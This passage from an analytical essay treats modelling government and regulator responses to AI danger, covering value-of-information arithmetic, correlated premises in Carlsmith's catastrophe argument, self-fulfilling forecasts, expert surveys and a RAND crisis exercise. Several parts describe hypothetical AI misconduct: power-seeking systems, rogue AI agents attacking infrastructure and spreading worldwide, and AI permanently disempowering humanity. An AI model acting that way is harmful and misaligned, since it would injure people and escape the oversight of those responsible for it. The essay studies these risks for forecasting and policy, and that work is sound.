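A regulator with this policy should pay up to 1.2 units per system for the existing tests. If the tests caught 90% of dangerous systems, its expected cost would fall to 5.0 units, so the improvement would be worth another 1.8. Perfect knowledge of which systems are dangerous would lower the expected cost from 8 units without tests to 4, because the regulator would pause only the dangerous ones. No test can therefore be worth more than 4 units.

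Warnings make the regulator 1.2 units better off by its own scores, even though they make a catastrophe more likely. Without any information, the regulator pauses every system and faces a 3% risk of catastrophe. When it relies on warnings, it leaves 80% of systems running and the risk rises to 5.8%. This avoids 4 units of losses from unnecessary pauses but adds 2.8 units of losses from catastrophes.

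Whether that is acceptable depends on the scores, and small changes to them can matter a great deal. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 150 units instead of 100, the regulator would do best to pause every system even without a warning, so the warning could not change its choice and would have no value. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would put the loss at far more than 150 times anything else on this scale. With their scores, an imperfect test has no value to an optimising regulator until it is good enough to justify letting some systems run. Anyone who uses a decision node to value safety evaluations therefore has to defend the scores in the utility node as well as the probabilities.

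Sometimes the arrows alone show that information is worthless. If the regulator has already read a test report, a newspaper's summary adds nothing, because it is connected to the danger only through the report. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a diagram with a single decision, any observation this check doesn't rule out would be valuable under some set of probabilities and scores. An analyst can therefore use the diagram to avoid gathering redundant evidence, but needs numbers to find out what the remaining evidence is worth. The method also covers only things the decision cannot affect. For example, a regulator could learn a test result before choosing, but not whether its own pause will succeed.

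These values are all calculated for a regulator that uses the information well. For the regulator that acts on 30% of warnings, better tests lower the combined expected cost of pauses and catastrophes from about 9.0 to 8.5 units, an improvement of 0.5 units, compared with 1.8 for the optimiser. If the better tests cost 1 unit per system, they are worth buying only for the optimiser.

### The optimiser is too good

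Using the optimiser's 5.8% in a forecast means assuming that the regulator reasons well, receives every warning, has the power to act in time, and cares about exactly what the modeller put in the utility node.

To test the last assumption, suppose officials optimise perfectly but treat a pause as a loss of 22 units instead of 5, because it angers the industry and the minister. After a warning from the original tests, they compare 30 units for letting the system run with 22 + 9 = 31 for pausing, so they never pause, and the risk is 10%. With the better tests, a warning raises the chance of danger to 69%, and they compare 34.6 units for letting the system run with 32.4 for pausing. They now pause after every warning, and the risk is 3.7%. A modeller who correctly assumed that the officials were rational, but had the loss from a pause wrong, would have reported a risk of 5.8% with the original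 tests. Real agencies contain many officials with different views, so their response would probably change more gradually.

False alarms cause a different problem, because they can make people less likely to act on later warnings. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, modelled the signal and the human response separately and made the response depend on people's memory of how good earlier alerts had been. A system that warns earlier may give people more time but also raise more false alarms. Weather forecasters often judge a forecast by assuming that its users weigh the cost of protection against the expected loss, which is how the optimising regulator decides whether to pause. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed that calculation so that the share of users who comply depends on the rate of false alarms.

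Adding this to the example can reverse the answer. Suppose that engineers reach 90% detection by making the tests more sensitive, and false alarms rise from 10% to 30% of safe systems. More than half of all warnings are now false. The optimiser still benefits, because a warning still makes danger likely enough to justify a pause. Its risk falls to 3.7%, and its expected cost falls from 6.8 to 5.8 units even with the additional pauses. But if the real regulator loses patience and acts on only 15% of warnings instead of 30%, its risk rises from 8.7% to 9.1%. The more sensitive tests raise the real regulator's risk whenever it acts on fewer than 20% of warnings, but an analyst who modelled it as an optimiser would still recommend them.

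To show this effect, the network needs an arrow from the false-alarm rate to the regulator's response. A decision node solved for the best policy does not supply that arrow. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) adds that before an organisation can react to true warnings, it needs channels that communicate warnings accurately and some way to filter them. In an AI company, the signal might be a strange test result that an engineer has to report to a manager, who has to report it to the regulator. Each of these people could be a parent of the pause node in the network.

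A decision node makes more sense as a forecast when something has pushed the chooser towards the best policy. Everitt and colleagues use influence diagrams this way to predict how machine learning systems will behave, because training adjusts such systems to do well on a known objective. Elections, budgets and lawsuits also put pressure on a regulator, but they don't optimise its behaviour for a known objective.

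The best policy is still worth calculating alongside the forecast. By the original scores, the optimiser's expected loss is 2.2 units lower than the real regulator's, using the same tests. Perfect detection would reduce the regulator's expected loss by only 0.7 units if the regulator still acted on 30% of warnings. In this example, most of the possible improvement comes from changing how the regulator behaves, and a modeller needs both nodes to see that.

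### One set of institutions behind two premises

So far, the institution has acted once, but in Carlsmith's tree human institutions affect at least two premises. Premise 4 (damage above $1 trillion) requires a poor response to early warnings, and premise 5 (permanent disempowerment) requires a poor response to the damage. A second invented calculation shows how estimating these premises separately can go wrong.

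Suppose that the world's institutions are either good or bad at handling AI, with equal probability, and that this affects both premises.

| Institutions | Premise 4 | Premise 5, if premise 4 is true | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Bad | 90% | 65% | 58.5% |
| Simple average | 65% | 40% | 32% |

The two premises have average probabilities of 65% and 40%, the same figures Carlsmith gave, and their product is 26%. But the probability that both are true is 32%, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 5.1% to 6.4% if his other four premises are unchanged.

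The chain rule, which multiplies conditional probabilities, is not at fault. It calls for the probability of premise 5 given that premise 4 has come true, and 40% is the average over institutions before anyone has learned that. If AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage, the institutions are probably bad:

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{premise 4})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.65}\approx69\%$$

Weighting the two kinds of institution by 69% and 31% gives premise 5 a probability of about 50%, and multiplying that by 65% gives the correct 32%. The mistake is to judge the response to the disaster as if it came from average institutions, which would quite likely have prevented it.

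Carlsmith may not have made this mistake. He defined each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, and his remark that things would be "looking dire" by that stage suggests that he adjusted premise 5 upward. If his 40% already includes the whole adjustment, 5.1% is the right product. But he also warned that people find it hard to imagine updating on earlier premises, and so may treat the premises "as less correlated than they are". Readers cannot tell how much of the adjustment the 40% includes.

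Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls a broader version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two was 25% by the same reasoning, but 74% on prediction markets. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, rather than the view he would have held after watching Trump win for months. He argues that even people who know they should update rarely update enough when the surprise is only hypothetical.

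One election is weak evidence for a general fallacy. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities all along, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a trap. Another reader, who had made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project, remembered the best forecasters there using the method all the time. So breaking a forecast into stages is probably fine for people who condition properly, though people disagree about how many do.

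A network makes the conditioning easier. The modeller adds a node for the quality of institutions, draws arrows from it to both premises, and asks experts how likely each premise is under good institutions and under bad ones. The experts no longer have to imagine a surprising disaster and work out what it would have taught them, because the modeller can calculate that update with Bayes' rule. A modeller could also avoid the problem by merging the two premises into one, but as Carlsmith points out, an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

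The correction need not raise the risk. A disaster reveals something about institutions, but it may also change them, for example by prompting the sweeping bans that Carlsmith considered possible. This second effect lowers the probability of premise 5 and needs its own arrow, from the damage to the response. Two forecasters who both give premise 5 a probability of 40% might be making opposite assumptions about which effect is larger. The 15% and 65% in the calculation above apply after the damage has occurred, so they already account for its effect on institutions.

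The same kind of dependence appears elsewhere in risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and consider this assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an attacker who passes the first step is more likely to pass the second. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives nuclear analysts guidance on a related problem called state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose an analyst uses the same uncertain failure rate for two identical valves. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, the average is 0.5%, and squaring it gives a chance of 25 in a million that both fail. The correct figure is 41 in a million, because either both valves have the low rate or both have the high one.

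For a funder, the shared node matters most in choosing a policy. In the Carlsmith example, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.2% if institutions were certain to be good and 11.6% if they were certain to be bad. A reform that raised the chance of good institutions from 50% to 60% would therefore cut the total from 6.4% to 5.3%, assuming that it changed the institutions themselves and not just their reputation. A funder using the tree might assume the reform helps only in the final emergency and lower premise 5 from 40% to 35%. The total would then fall from 5.1% to 4.5%, a little over half the benefit, because the tree doesn't show that better institutions would also have responded to the earlier warnings.

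## Should another party's choice be given a probability?

Assigning a probability to the regulator's response means estimating how likely somebody is to choose to act. Some philosophers think such a probability is useless to the person making the choice, and some climate researchers have refused to assign one even to other people's choices.

### The chooser's own options

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options. Levi called this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". Theorists often define someone's probability for an event by the odds at which they would bet on it, and one argument for the thesis concerns such bets.

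Suppose a minister is deciding whether to pause an AI system, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she does. If she intends to pause, the ticket is worth buying even at $90. If she doesn't, she should buy it only if the profit is large enough to change her mind. The price she would pay therefore depends on what she wants to do and doesn't measure how likely she thinks a pause is. Rabinowicz examines this argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, along with the simpler argument that a probability for her own choice would be no use to her.

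The regulator in the earlier example would have no use for a probability of its own choice. After a warning, it compared an expected cost of 30 units for letting the system run with 14 for pausing. Neither figure depends on how likely the regulator is to pause. If an adviser pointed out that it acts on only 30% of warnings, both costs would stay the same and pausing would still be the better choice.

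Rabinowicz nevertheless concludes that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, goes further and argues that it is perfectly rational to assign probabilities to one's own choices. A diner might think in the afternoon that she will probably order red wine that evening, and Hájek denies that she must give up this opinion once she starts to choose. The betting argument looks weak here, because the diner may still have an opinion even though a bet is a bad way to measure it. A bet that she will order red gives her a new reason to order it.

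Levi replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that Rabinowicz overstated the thesis. Levi and Spohn claimed only that probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation, not that such probabilities are contradictory in themselves.

The decision theorist James Joyce defended these probabilities on other grounds. He argued that a person's belief about what she is deciding to do helps cause the action, so we need such beliefs to explain how decisions lead to actions. But he accepted that these beliefs do not justify the action. Liu and Price argue that Joyce therefore agrees with the thesis in effect, and in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2018) they call the dispute largely terminological, or relative to the model. That seems right for risk modelling. The minister may have an opinion about what she will do, but it should not affect her comparison of the options.

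*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting an action from deciding to do it. Neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a volunteer's thoughts and behaviour, then tell him that they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and predicts that he will go. He has not decided to go, because a decision rests on reasons for acting and his prediction rests only on evidence about what will happen.

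### A government reading about itself

A published risk estimate can put a government in a similar position, because the estimate may already include a forecast of what that government will do. In the earlier example, the risk is 8.7% if the regulator acts on 30% of warnings. Suppose the government considers any risk below 9% tolerable and therefore tells the regulator to ignore warnings. The risk then rises to 10%, because the 8.7% estimate assumed that the regulator would act on some of them.

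Once a warning has arrived, the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the system keeps running and 9% if the regulator pauses it. An insurer who expects a pause 30% of the time should put the risk at 23.7%. The minister has to choose between the two options, and 23.7% is the risk of neither, so a report written for her should give both the 30% and the 9%.

A government can still benefit from forecasting its own future behaviour. Suppose it is considering a law that would trigger a pause automatically after every warning. If it assumes that its officials would always pause anyway, the law looks worthless. But if they would act on only 30% of warnings, as the evidence indicates, the law reduces the risk from 8.7% to 5.8%. Ministers also have to forecast the behaviour of parliaments, courts and their own successors. Levi's argument applies only to the options a person is choosing among now, so it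 is not a reason to leave probabilities out of a model of someone else's choices.

### The climate scenarios

The best-known case against assigning probabilities to other people's choices comes from climate science. In 2000, the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, published a special report on future greenhouse gas emissions. According to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), the report contained 40 scenarios, produced with six computer models, and the panel argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. In *2.2 Scenarios*, part of its 2001 assessment, the panel explained that probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" to structural shifts in societies because the long-range future is indeterminate.

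In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* to experts withholding probabilities. Risk combines the probability of an outcome with its consequences, so policymakers who know only what could happen cannot judge how much to spend on preventing it. He also argued that if experts did not give probabilities, other people would supply their own.

Climate researchers who needed a probability distribution for future warming once treated 35 emissions scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting makes the result depend on how the scenario writers divided up the possibilities. If they write three scenarios with high emissions and one with low, high emissions get a 75% chance. If they then split the low scenario into three variants, the chance falls to 50%, though nobody has learned anything about the world.

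Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, neither of which is available for social futures. In their view, each social future results from a long series of interdependent choices, which the scenario writer has to follow through.

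The argument about frequencies would also rule out probabilities that researchers already estimate. Nobody can repeat the experiment of doubling the Earth's carbon dioxide, yet Lempert and colleagues describe several research groups that have estimated probability distributions for the resulting warming by comparing climate models with the temperature record. Forecasters also make and score predictions about elections and wars, which are human choices that happen once. Interdependence isn't a good objection either. Because population, technology and energy use depend on one another, their probabilities can't be estimated separately and multiplied, but a Bayesian network can represent that dependence.

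A better reason for treating human choices differently is that people can read a forecast and change what they do. Governments may change their policies because of what the IPCC publishes, whereas the climate will respond to carbon dioxide in the same way regardless. Terrorism analysts face a related problem when attackers adapt to defences. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call behaviour that responds to information "reflexive" and consider it largely intractable for prediction.

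Whether scenarios need probabilities also depends on who is using them. A city planning flood defences for 2080 has almost no control over world emissions, so it needs some idea of how likely each scenario is, and Schneider's argument applies to it. Governments negotiating a limit on emissions are jointly choosing among the scenarios, and a forecast that they will probably choose high emissions is no reason to do so. Each government is in both positions, because it chooses its own emissions and has to forecast everyone else's.

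### Doing without a single probability

In a 2004 paper, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues proposed a way around the dispute. They distinguished two ways of using uncertain information. In "predict-then-act", experts first agree on probabilities, and analysts then find the policy with the best expected result. In "assess-risk-of-policy", analysts start with the available policies and look for the circumstances in which each would fail. Lempert and colleagues recommend the second approach under deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values that should be used to rank the outcomes.

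The method suits someone who has to plan around a regulator. Suppose a hospital network would lose 100 units in a catastrophe and can buy backup systems that would halve the loss. With the original tests, if the regulator acts on a share r of warnings, the risk is 0.10 − 0.042r, and the expected benefit of the backup systems is

$$50\,(0.10-0.042\,r)=5-2.1\,r$$

If the systems cost 2.5 units, the network should buy them whatever the regulator does, because the benefit never falls below 2.9. If they cost 4 units, it should buy them only if r is below about 48%. Its managers then need to agree only on whether the regulator would act on more or less than about half of its warnings, not on an exact forecast. That is much easier than choosing between 20% and 35%.

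Lempert and colleagues admit that this approach is at least as subjective as the other. The analyst still chooses the model, the range of inputs and the policies to compare, and somebody has to decide which failures to accept. In the hospital example, the 48% threshold holds only if the chance that the system is dangerous is 20%. If the 20% figure were also in dispute, the network would need to know which combinations of the two numbers justify the purchase.

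The argument resumed in 2020, after a proposal that the IPCC assign best-estimate probabilities to all emissions scenarios. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) replied that a single set of probabilities is neither necessary nor robust, and that planners should look for strategies that work across many scenarios. But it agreed that RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, is not among the most likely. That is a rough judgement of probability. Without any such judgements, planners can't explain why they leave out the most far-fetched scenarios.

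### When a forecast changes the response

A published forecast can make itself wrong. If an estimate of 10% frightens a government into acting, the risk is no longer 10%. To publish a single correct number, a forecaster has to find one that remains correct after people have read it.

Write F(p) for the risk once the forecaster has published p and people have reacted. The forecast is consistent with the reaction when

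$$p^*=F(p^*)$$

Suppose the regulator acts on more warnings when the published risk is higher, starting from none at 0% and reaching all of them at 10%. Below that level it acts on a share 10p of warnings, so

$$F(p)=0.10-0.042\times10p=0.10-0.42\,p$$

| Published risk | Share of warnings acted on | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 5.8% |
| 5.8% | 58% | 7.6% |
| 7.04% | 70.4% | 7.04% |

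Only an estimate of 7.04% remains accurate once it is published. Publishing 10%, the risk if nobody acts, prompts a response that lowers the risk below that figure. The risk is 5.8% if the regulator always acts, but publishing that estimate makes the regulator less careful, so the actual risk is higher.

A consistent number always exists if F is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published risk causes only a small change in the actual risk. F(0) cannot be below 0 and F(1) cannot be above 1, so the graph of F must meet the line where the published and actual risks are equal. If a more alarming forecast never increases the actual risk, there is only one consistent number.

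Continuity fails if the government follows a strict rule. Suppose it acts on every warning when the published risk is 8% or more and ignores them all otherwise. Publishing 8% or more then produces a risk of 5.8%, and publishing anything lower produces 10%, so no published number matches the risk it produces. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the more general claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and even if its choices are not random. The simplest example would be an agent who reads each prediction and does the opposite.

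Uncertainty about the government's rule can restore a consistent forecast. If the forecaster thinks the chance that the government acts rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 7% to certainty at 9%, then 7.97% is consistent. But a forecaster who published a number, watched the reaction and corrected it would keep overshooting. Publishing 7.5%, for example, would produce a risk of about 9%.

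More than one forecast can also be self-consistent if people want to do what they expect others to do. Suppose AI companies are willing to pause only if they believe their competitors will. If a trusted forecaster gives an industry-wide pause a 90% chance, the companies prepare for one, and 90% may be right. A forecast of 5% may also be right, because then nobody prepares. The forecaster cannot tell from evidence about the companies which number to publish, and the choice influences whether they pause.

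All of these calculations require the forecaster to know how people would react to every number that could be published. That is harder than estimating r, because history contains reactions only to numbers that were published. The problem disappears when the readers have no influence on the outcome, or when a funder keeps its estimate private. It shrinks if the forecaster publishes a separate number for each response. "10% if the government ignores warnings, 5.8% if it acts on all of them" remains true whichever the government does, even under the strict rule that would make any single published number wrong.

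### Estimates under a stated response

Dessai and Hulme, despite their doubts about prediction, saw considerable scope for combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. For a set of possible responses s, the total risk is

$$P(C)=\sum_s P(C\mid s)\,P(s)$$

The modeller can publish the risk under each response and leave P(s), the probability of the response, to readers who need a total.

The question must specify what "if the government responds" means. In the earlier example, the risk was 9% for the systems the regulator chose to pause, but 3% if a government paused every system. Experts asked for "the risk if the regulator pauses" could reasonably give either number. A forecaster using the formula above needs the 9%, while a government considering a universal pause needs the 3%.

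Prominent estimates of AI risk treat humanity's response in at least three ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following century at about one in six, with AI contributing about one in ten. These figures include the response he expects. He thinks humanity will probably take the risks more seriously as they grow, so assuming business as usual would overstate the danger. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove before its turn. In this comparison, the expected response cuts the total risk from one in three to one in six. He doesn't say how much of the reduction applies to AI.

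An estimate that includes people's expected efforts to reduce a risk suits a reader who wants to know what will probably happen. It is less useful to someone deciding how hard to try, because it already assumes how hard people will try. It can also change for two reasons, which Ord distinguishes in a later discussion of climate change. People reduced the danger by lowering emissions, and new evidence about the climate's sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller than people feared. If Ord had published only a revised total, readers could not have told how much of the change was due to climate policy.

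In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe separately under two responses. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 and involved 272 experts. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments kept their existing practices but added no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by late 2030.

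| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The experts evidently thought that ordinary, affordable measures would achieve a lot, but the study does not estimate how likely they are to be adopted. A reader who gives them a 40% chance, and business as usual the other 60%, should put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 17.7%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that governments will do much more than is cost-effective, such as imposing a long pause, or will weaken the rules they have.

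Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid pushing the experts towards particular numbers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law, so the 12% is an average over unspecified policies. The condition also overlaps with failure of governance, one of the 24 risks in the study, because an expert told to assume that governments make sensible efforts has already ruled out part of that risk.

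A reader also cannot add the risks together. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they all occurred together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

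The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that AI development won't be deliberately slowed in any substantial way, and gives no estimate for a slowdown. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones and no AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first forecast explicitly assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the second milestone depends on much the same progress.

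The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, instead has two endings that start from roughly the same premises, one in which the race continues and one in which there is a slowdown. They show how much the choice might matter, but a reader would need a probability for each to get an overall forecast.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Response assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
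| Ord: 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century from 2020 | Whatever he expects humanity to do |
| Saeri and colleagues: 21.5% | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new measures specific to AI |
| Saeri and colleagues: 12% | The same | The same | Pragmatic, cost-effective efforts |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

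Ord's 10% and the experts' 12% are hardly comparable. The experts estimated the chance of a $100 billion loss, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's premise 4 and far less than the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects that Ord considered. The periods also differ by a factor of twenty. Even for the same event and period, the estimates would not be equivalent, because Ord averaged over every response he thought possible, whereas the experts assumed one. The AI Futures figures concern what AI will be able to do, not the chance of catastrophe, so someone could accept the highest of them and still think disaster unlikely.

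Making the AI Futures forecast unconditional requires a probability for a slowdown. If someone accepts 50% for the second milestone, gives a slowdown a 20% chance and thinks it would certainly delay the milestone beyond 2027, the result is 40%. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues try to make a slowdown more likely by calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such systems. If companies pause early in 2027 and the milestones don't arrive, the forecast will not have been wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

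## Where could the numbers for an institution's choice come from?

The 30% of warnings that the regulator acted on in the earlier example was a made-up figure, used only to do the arithmetic. To estimate the figure for a real regulator, a modeller could ask experts, watch people act out a crisis, or count how often governments have acted in past cases.

### Asking experts

The MTAIR members wanted experts to put probabilities on their map, but in 2021 they said they were not ready to ask, because experts who mean different things by "advanced AI" will give dates for it that can't be compared. They planned to start by asking experts about the terms, using a method borrowed from anthropology and sociology. The interviewer gives the expert cards with AI safety terms on them, asks the expert to sort the cards into groups, and asks why some belong together. The members had tried this among themselves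 but not with outside experts, and they had not worked out how to summarise the results.

Questions about institutions are at least as ambiguous. If two experts are asked whether governments would respond adequately to a warning, one might picture a product recall within a week and the other a treaty within ten years.

It is also unclear whom to ask. The MTAIR members suggested AI safety researchers for some questions and machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists for others, but none of these people study governments. The members also suspected that experts may be better at proposing how things work than at predicting what will happen, and that generalist forecasters may predict better than experts do.

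They observe that an expert asked how fast computer hardware will improve may answer that it depends on economic growth, and the modeller can then add growth to the network. A chance node for an institution's choice can get its inputs in the same way. For example, an expert who thinks a pause is likely after a public disaster but unlikely after a confidential report has supplied an input (the type of event) as well as two probabilities.

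For their cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues used a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert gives a best guess and a range, which is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the same group answers every question in a model because the answers are related. A modeller could ask a panel about a regulator in the same way. The panel's range would show how unsure its members were, but they could all be wrong for the same reason.

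Experts are scarce and their time is expensive, so some modellers use language models in their place. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that nobody had validated this approach, though they were keen to see it tested. Simulated experts have given coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but a coherent set of probabilities can still be far too high. A language model could also play the regulator in thousands of simulated crises, but that would measure how often the language model orders a pause. It would provide little evidence about officials unless somebody had first compared the two in the same crisis.

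### Which answers would change a forecast?

For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers asked which future events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a small Bayesian network in which each event raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome. Interviewees learned the idea in about ten minutes, and the team turned their suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

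Two groups then rated a selection of the questions. One was eight superforecasters who all put the chance of extinction below 1%. The other was 11 experts whose estimates averaged about 17%. Each expert saw only some of the questions.

McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it measures how far an answer would move someone's belief, whereas the value of a warning to the regulator was how far it improved a decision. Suppose someone gives extinction a probability p, and learning the answer to a question would change this to q. The size of the change is

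$$D(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The measure averages D over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is, and divides by the most that any question could achieve:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{yes})\,D(q_{\text{yes}},p)+P(\text{no})\,D(q_{\text{no}},p)}{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}$$

A score of 100% means that the answer to a question would settle whether extinction will happen. One superforecaster gave extinction a probability of 0.1%. This person thought there was a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, and would raise their estimate of extinction to 10% if that happened. If it did not happen, the estimate would have to fall to 0.05%. The question of whether it will happen scores 25%, which is very high for an event with a 0.5% chance.

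Several questions concerned what people or institutions would do.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: effect on extinction risk | Score | Experts: effect on extinction risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel then finds that the global response has not noticeably reduced the danger | 6% | ×23 | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
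| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 38% | ×2.4 | 1.6% | ×1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 38% | ×1.3 | 0.5% | ×4.2 | 10.2% |
| By 2050, charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply | 31% | ×1.0 | 0.3% | ×0.9 | 0.3% |

The failed response to a million deaths had the highest average score of anything the superforecasters rated. That score may not justify giving the human response its own node, because the question combines two events, the deaths and the poor response to them. A 6% chance could mean a 10% chance of the deaths and a 60% chance of a poor response to them, or the reverse. The 23-fold increase might also come almost entirely from the deaths. Measuring how much the response matters would require asking the same forecasters about a world in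 which AI kills a million people and governments then respond well.

The last row is relevant to the idea of a shared node for the quality of institutions. A general decline in institutions hardly changed anyone's forecast, perhaps because a corrupt government can still stop a dangerous AI system. But the question would also count a collapse in American charitable giving as decline, and that is a poor indicator of how a regulator would behave.

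These ratings are fragile. The question about AI systems restricting people's lives scored 3.6% on average among the superforecasters, but without the person who scored it at 25%, the average would be about 0.5%. No difference between the questions' average scores was statistically significant. When seven of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey in 2024, the group's average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25%, largely because two of them had become more worried. McCaslin and colleagues also did not ask whether the events would cause extinction or only be signs that it was coming, so a funder could not use the multipliers to predict what a better response would achieve.

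One better-supported result is that the study's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. Before the main survey, colleagues who knew the worried experts well tried to choose the questions those experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ratings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own scores. If people who know an expert well can mispredict the expert's judgement this badly, a language model's imitation of that judgement needs checking too.

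Even a careful panel may never learn whether it was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasting tournaments depend on feedback, which is slow for existential risks. Forecasts about regulators can be checked sooner. If a forecaster predicts whether an agency will restrict an AI model this year, the answer will be known by January.

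### Acting out a crisis

A researcher can give officials a simulated crisis instead of asking experts what officials would do. RAND, an American research organisation, did this four times in 2025, using the same scenario of AI out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

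About 50 people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, some of them very senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The share of current and former officials varied by group, from one of 12 players in the third to everyone in the fourth.

Evidence about who was responsible influenced the players most. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to fight China while cooperating closely with it. Uncertainty about further attacks also made players favour more aggressive action.

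The groups thought some measures made sense whoever was to blame, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Once they knew that AI was responsible, every group wanted to fight back. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but doubted that the government could do it, because it would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines, and some of those companies were abroad.

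A modeller can use this to decide which nodes and arrows to include. The model needs a node for whom the government blames, with an arrow from it to the response, and another node for whether the government can shut systems down. The probabilities have to come from somewhere else. Suppose, for illustration, that the government would cooperate with China 80% of the time if it blamed a rogue AI, 10% if it blamed China and 40% if it did not know. Suppose also that after an attack by a rogue AI, it correctly blames the AI 30% of the time, blames China 20% of the time and otherwise remains unsure. It then cooperates 46% of the time. If better investigators raised the chance of correctly blaming the AI to 70% and cut the chance of blaming China to 10%, cooperation would rise to 65%, even if the government's attitude to China did not change.

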